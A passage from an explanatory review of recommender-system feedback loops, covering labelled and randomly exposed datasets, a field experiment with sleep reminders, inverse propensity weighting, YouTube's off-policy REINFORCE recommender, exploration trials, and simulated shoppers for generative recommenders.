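The order is plausible, but the 11% for listeners who saw neither recommendations nor download counts suggests that the method also picks up tastes people simply share. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 because that separated the cases best, and did not measure it. The scores are therefore better for ranking datasets than for estimating the size of a loop.

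Labels make some of this inference unnecessary. Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) released *Yambda-5B*, a dataset of 4.79 billion actions by a million users of the streaming service Yandex Music, with a label on each action that came from a recommendation. Recommendations led to 48.7% of the listens. Recommended music received 1.7 likes per 100 listens, compared with 2.2 for music people had found themselves. Dislikes, a narrow measure, came to 0.25 per 100 listens in both groups.

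The 48.7% is also a rough real-world value for how often users pick from recommendations, which simulations usually have to assume. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, each simulated user picks from the recommender's list with a set probability and otherwise chooses alone. But the label covers only direct prompts, so someone who searches for a singer they first heard in a recommendation counts as choosing alone. Someone who plays a recommended favourite might also have played it anyway. The log also leaves out tracks that the service offered and nobody played.

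If a platform shows users some items at random, at least part of its log covers items the recommender did not choose. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset from the video app Kuaishou. Each time the app prepared a list of recommendations, it had a fixed, undisclosed probability of replacing one video with a random one from a pool of 7,583. Users did not know about the replacements. Over about two weeks, the 27,285 people in the final dataset received 1,186,059 random videos, roughly 43 each. The log records 12 kinds of reaction, including likes and viewing time.

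Earlier datasets with random exposure were much less useful for sequence models. Coat has only 4,640 ratings of randomly chosen items. Open Bandit has 2.7 million random impressions, but they cover only 80 items, and the dataset omits user identities, so researchers can't reconstruct a person's history.

A model that copies the old recommender gains no unfair advantage when researchers test it on random videos. KuaiRand still covers only a small part of the app, with 7,583 videos in its random pool compared with 32 million in the ordinary log. It also includes only people who saw at least ten random videos, which favours heavy users. It records how people reacted to videos the recommender would not have chosen, but not what the recommender would have done after learning from those reactions.

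### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, tracked a live feedback loop for two months after a small randomised change. To reduce late-night viewing, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed, for about a week from 29 April 2022. The boost applied to a random tenth of users, only between 1 and 5 a.m., and ended for each user once one such video had appeared in their feed.

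The researchers compared 100,000 people from each group. A reminder reached 18.5% of the boosted group and 2.3% of the others. During the campaign, the boosted group spent 14.75% more time in the app at night and 2.2% more overall. Total use then stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues explain this as the correction of a gap in the recommender's data. It had been showing some people too little celebrity content to learn from their reactions that they wanted more. The reminders produced those reactions, and the recommender kept adjusting the feed after the boost ended. Over the next eight weeks, the boosted group's feeds had a 3.9% higher share of gaming videos than the control group's and a 2.4% lower share of videos about books. Categories that had often appeared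 alongside celebrity content tended to gain most. Live-stream viewing, which the feed does not control, stayed the same.

The researchers inferred the model's update from the feeds and did not observe it directly. People also played a larger share of the videos they received in almost all categories. A better-matched feed could explain this, but so could an advertisement that made people want more of this content. Among the people the boost actually reached, the estimated rise in night-time use is 93%, which is surprisingly large for one clip of under 30 seconds.

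Whether the loop did harm here depends on how harm is defined. It defeated the campaign's purpose, but people may have received videos they liked better. The experiment measured time in the app, not sleep or satisfaction. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* calls the evidence on systemic effects sparse and often contradictory. The earlier field experiments that Luo and colleagues review suggest that a recommender's effect on variety depends heavily on its design.

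### Weighting clicks by the chance of exposure

Inverse propensity weighting corrects a log for what the old recommender chose to show. The propensity $\beta(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the old recommender showed item $a$ to a user with history $x$. If a new recommender would show it with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$, and $r_t$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the new recommender's expected clicks per impression are approximately

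$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid x_t)}\, r_t$$

In the earlier socks example, the shop showed the grey pair 1,110 times and the blue pair 100 times. To estimate how a recommender that always showed one pair would do, the shop can count each click on that pair as 1 divided by the pair's share of the impressions.

| | Grey socks | Blue socks |
|---|---|---|
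| Share of impressions | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Clicks | 111 | 10 |
| Weight of each click | 1.09 | 12.1 |
| Weighted clicks | 121 | 121 |
| Typical chance error in weighted clicks | ±11 | ±36 |
| Weighted clicks, no weight above 5 | 121 | 50 |

Dividing 121 by the 1,210 impressions gives the true rate of 10% for both pairs. But chance could easily add or remove three clicks on the blue pair, which would move its estimate of 121 by 36. The method has high variance because rarely shown items get large weights, so a few lucky clicks can dominate training.

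Capping the weights is the simplest way to reduce the chance error. A cap of 5 reduces the blue pair's chance error to 15, but it also cuts the pair's estimate to 50, which restores much of the original bias. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) instead subtracts a baseline from the rewards and corrects for it. It derives the baseline that minimises the variance while keeping the estimate unbiased.

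Weighting corrects the step in the loop where heavy exposure is mistaken for popularity. It can't help an item the old recommender never showed, because there are no clicks to weight. Even in the socks example, the blue pair has a propensity above zero only because the shop showed it at the start. After that, its chance of being shown was zero. The calculation pools the two periods as if that chance had stayed the same, so the result would be wrong if people's tastes had changed between them.

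### YouTube's recurrent recommender

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, used this weighting to train one of the models that propose videos on YouTube. The model summarises a user's history in a recurrent state. The team tried the LSTM and the GRU, then chose a simpler unit because it was stable and cheap to compute:

$$s_{t+1} = z_t \odot \tanh(s_t) + i_t \odot \tanh(W u_t)$$

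Here $u_t$ represents the latest video, and the gates $z_t$ and $i_t$ control how much of the old state and the new video the unit keeps. A softmax turns the state into a probability for each of millions of videos. The training method, REINFORCE, raises the probability of a recommended video in proportion to the reward that followed, which reflects clicks and viewing over the next 4 to 10 hours.

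The log came from several older recommenders, so the team multiplied each update by $\pi/\beta$, the probability that the new model would recommend the video divided by the probability that the older ones would. This is called off-policy correction because the data comes from a different policy (a rule for choosing what to recommend) than the one in training. Nobody had recorded $\beta$, and some of the older systems always made the same choice in the same situation, so a second softmax on the same recurrent state estimated how often the mixture of older systems would recommend each video. It learned from every impression, while the main softmax learned only from videos that received a reward.

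In a simulation of the correction with ten items, item 1 has a reward of 1, item 2 a reward of 2, and so on up to item 10. The old recommender shows the worst items most, with item 1 getting 10 of every 55 impressions and item 10 getting one. Without the correction, the new model's probabilities settle in proportion to reward times exposure, so items 5 and 6 get 13.6% each and item 10, the best, gets 4.5%. With the correction, the model learns to choose item 10.

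YouTube shows many videos at once, though, and a model that puts all its probability on one video is a poor guide to the other places on the page. If the page holds $K$ independent draws, a video with probability $\pi$ appears on it with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Training on that quantity multiplies each update by

$$\lambda_K = K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

With $K = 16$, a video with a probability of 1% gets 13.8 times the ordinary update, and one with a probability of 20% gets 0.56 times the ordinary update. Once a video is likely to appear somewhere on the page, training mostly stops raising its probability, which leaves room for other videos.

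| Live test | Compared with | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy correction | Weighting by reward only | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, $K = 16$ | Ordinary correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Cap on weights raised from 20 to 148 | Top-K correction, cap of 20 | −0.52% | Not given |

The correction acted on the mechanism it targeted, nearly tripling the share of proposals from outside the old model's most frequent choices. The benefit to viewers is less certain. Chen and colleagues take the rise in videos viewed as a sign of more enjoyment, but watch time did not change significantly, so the rise could equally mean slightly shorter viewings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against adding the gains together, because each improvement became the baseline for the next test.

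The YouTube team weighted only the current recommendation and ignored how the old and new systems would differ later in the session. This introduces some bias but avoids multiplying many ratios. If the new system were twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten recommendations in a row, the full weight would be $2^{10}$, or 1,024. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses such products over several steps to optimise whole sessions.

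### Exploration and its price

Exploration means deliberately recommending items whose appeal is uncertain, which may lose some clicks in the short term. It intervenes in the loop earlier than weighting does, because it shows users the blue socks in the first place.

YouTube ruled out wholly random recommendations because some were likely to be inappropriate. The model of Chen and colleagues always included the most probable videos and drew the rest at random from a longer list of good candidates, according to their probabilities. This did not significantly change the time people spent watching. To measure the value of the extra data, the team trained two models on data from the same 90% of users, who were served without randomness. One model also learned from another 5% served without randomness, and the other from 5% served with it. Using the second model together with random choices raised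 watch time by 0.07%.

An ordinary live test can easily miss the benefit of exploration. If half the users explore and find a good new video, the recommender soon offers it to the other half too. GRU4Rec's discoveries spread to its rival this way on a video site. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) prevented this on a very large short-video platform by splitting the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users explore their own 5% of the videos, and a control group sees only a separate 5%.

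The exploring group's recommender reserved places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had collected a set number of positive reactions, it no longer qualified for these places, and the researchers counted only the reactions it received after that. Over three months, exploration produced more hits as well as more modest successes, with 48% more videos passing 10,000 of these later reactions and 54% more passing 10 million.

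Su and colleagues then tested whether viewers benefit from a larger supply of such videos. For four weeks, they hid a random share of the videos from some users. The number of satisfied daily users, which they estimated with a model of survey answers, fell roughly in proportion to the share hidden, and the loss grew over time. This supports exploration only indirectly, because hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, which exploration would not have added.

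Their second method directs exploration towards videos whose predictions are least certain. It replaces a ranking score with a random draw around the model's prediction, and the draw varies more for videos unlike those in the training data. If the model learned about each video separately, the variance at the team's setting would be 10 divided by the video's number of past impressions. A video that viewers have a 50% chance of finishing would then typically get scores between 27% and 73% after 10 impressions, and between 47% and 53% after 1,000. In a six-week test, positive reactions to new videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose.

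### Impressions and rare items

Training on impressions can weaken the loop or strengthen it, depending on how the model uses them. Pinterest used ignored Pins as negative examples, so its model learned from real refusals instead of assumed ones. Liu's team counted XING's impressions as weak signs of interest, which taught its model to copy the existing recommender. Neither method provides information about items that nobody has seen.

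When a log doesn't record impressions, researchers sometimes estimate exposure from popularity. Wang (2023), in *Exploring Popularity Bias in Session-based Recommendation*, sets an item's propensity proportional to $n^{(\gamma+1)/2}$, where $n$ is its number of recorded actions and $\gamma$ is fitted to each log. This estimate can't separate good items from heavily promoted ones. With $\gamma = 1$, propensity is proportional to $n$, so dividing $n$ by it would make every item look equally attractive.

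Wang avoids that problem by using the estimate only to sort test cases. On the shop log Diginetica, GRU4Rec's hit rate on the 10% of cases with the lowest propensity was 70% of its hit rate on the 10% with the highest, compared with 40% for a nearest-neighbour method. GRU4Rec's advantage was smaller on a second shop log and on music, but it was present in both, so GRU4Rec handled rare items better. Giving GRU4Rec more weight in low-propensity cases and the neighbour method more weight in the others raised the hit rate on Diginetica from 0.500 to 0.553.

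A sequence model can still concentrate its recommendations on a small share of items. In the Yandex tests, SASRec's top-ten lists for all test users together covered 2.1% of the 9.4 million tracks, while random lists covered 82%. Any accurate model will concentrate somewhat, because many tracks have almost no listeners.

### Generative recommenders and simulated shoppers

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, trained recommenders on the choices of simulated shoppers to see whether semantic IDs change the loop. A language model wrote each shopper's profile from a real customer's Amazon reviews. In each of 15 rounds, the recommender offered five products, a language model playing the shopper chose one, and the recommender retrained on the enlarged log.

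The overlap columns below compare the lists of two shoppers after the last round. Two lists of five products with two in common score 0.25. The concentration columns give the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every product appears equally often and close to 1 if a few products get nearly all the impressions.

| Model | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Concentration, toys, round 1 | Concentration, toys, round 15 |
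|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative models narrow what people see by less than the other two models do. The results for office products support this, but for toys, OneRec ended with the highest overlap, and from the first round both generative models concentrated impressions on few products. SASRec worsened most as the loop ran.

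In the generative models, the narrowing happened mainly in the first pieces of the code. On office products, the ten most common first pieces accounted for 27% of TIGER's recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. Larger models narrowed less. On toys, a OneRec model with 3 billion weights still used 129 of the 256 possible first pieces at the end, compared with 63 for one with 0.5 billion. The experiment didn't include OneRec's training on its own ranked outputs, which is an additional loop.

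Each result comes from a single run. The simulated shoppers had to choose one of the five products every time, so after 15 rounds about 60% of the log consisted of choices the recommender had prompted. *EchoTrace* (2026), which simulates recommenders built on language models, instead keeps the real timing and amount of each user's activity.

Simulated users might also help correct the loop by supplying reactions to items that no real person has seen. In 2018 Chen and colleagues dismissed this for YouTube because they could not simulate realistic behaviour. Language models may have changed that, but Yang and colleagues did not check their simulated shoppers' choices against those of real shoppers. They also based the simulated shoppers' tastes on real histories, which earlier recommendations may have shaped. A recommender trained on such choices would learn partly from the old loop and partly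 from the language model's general predictions of what people buy.
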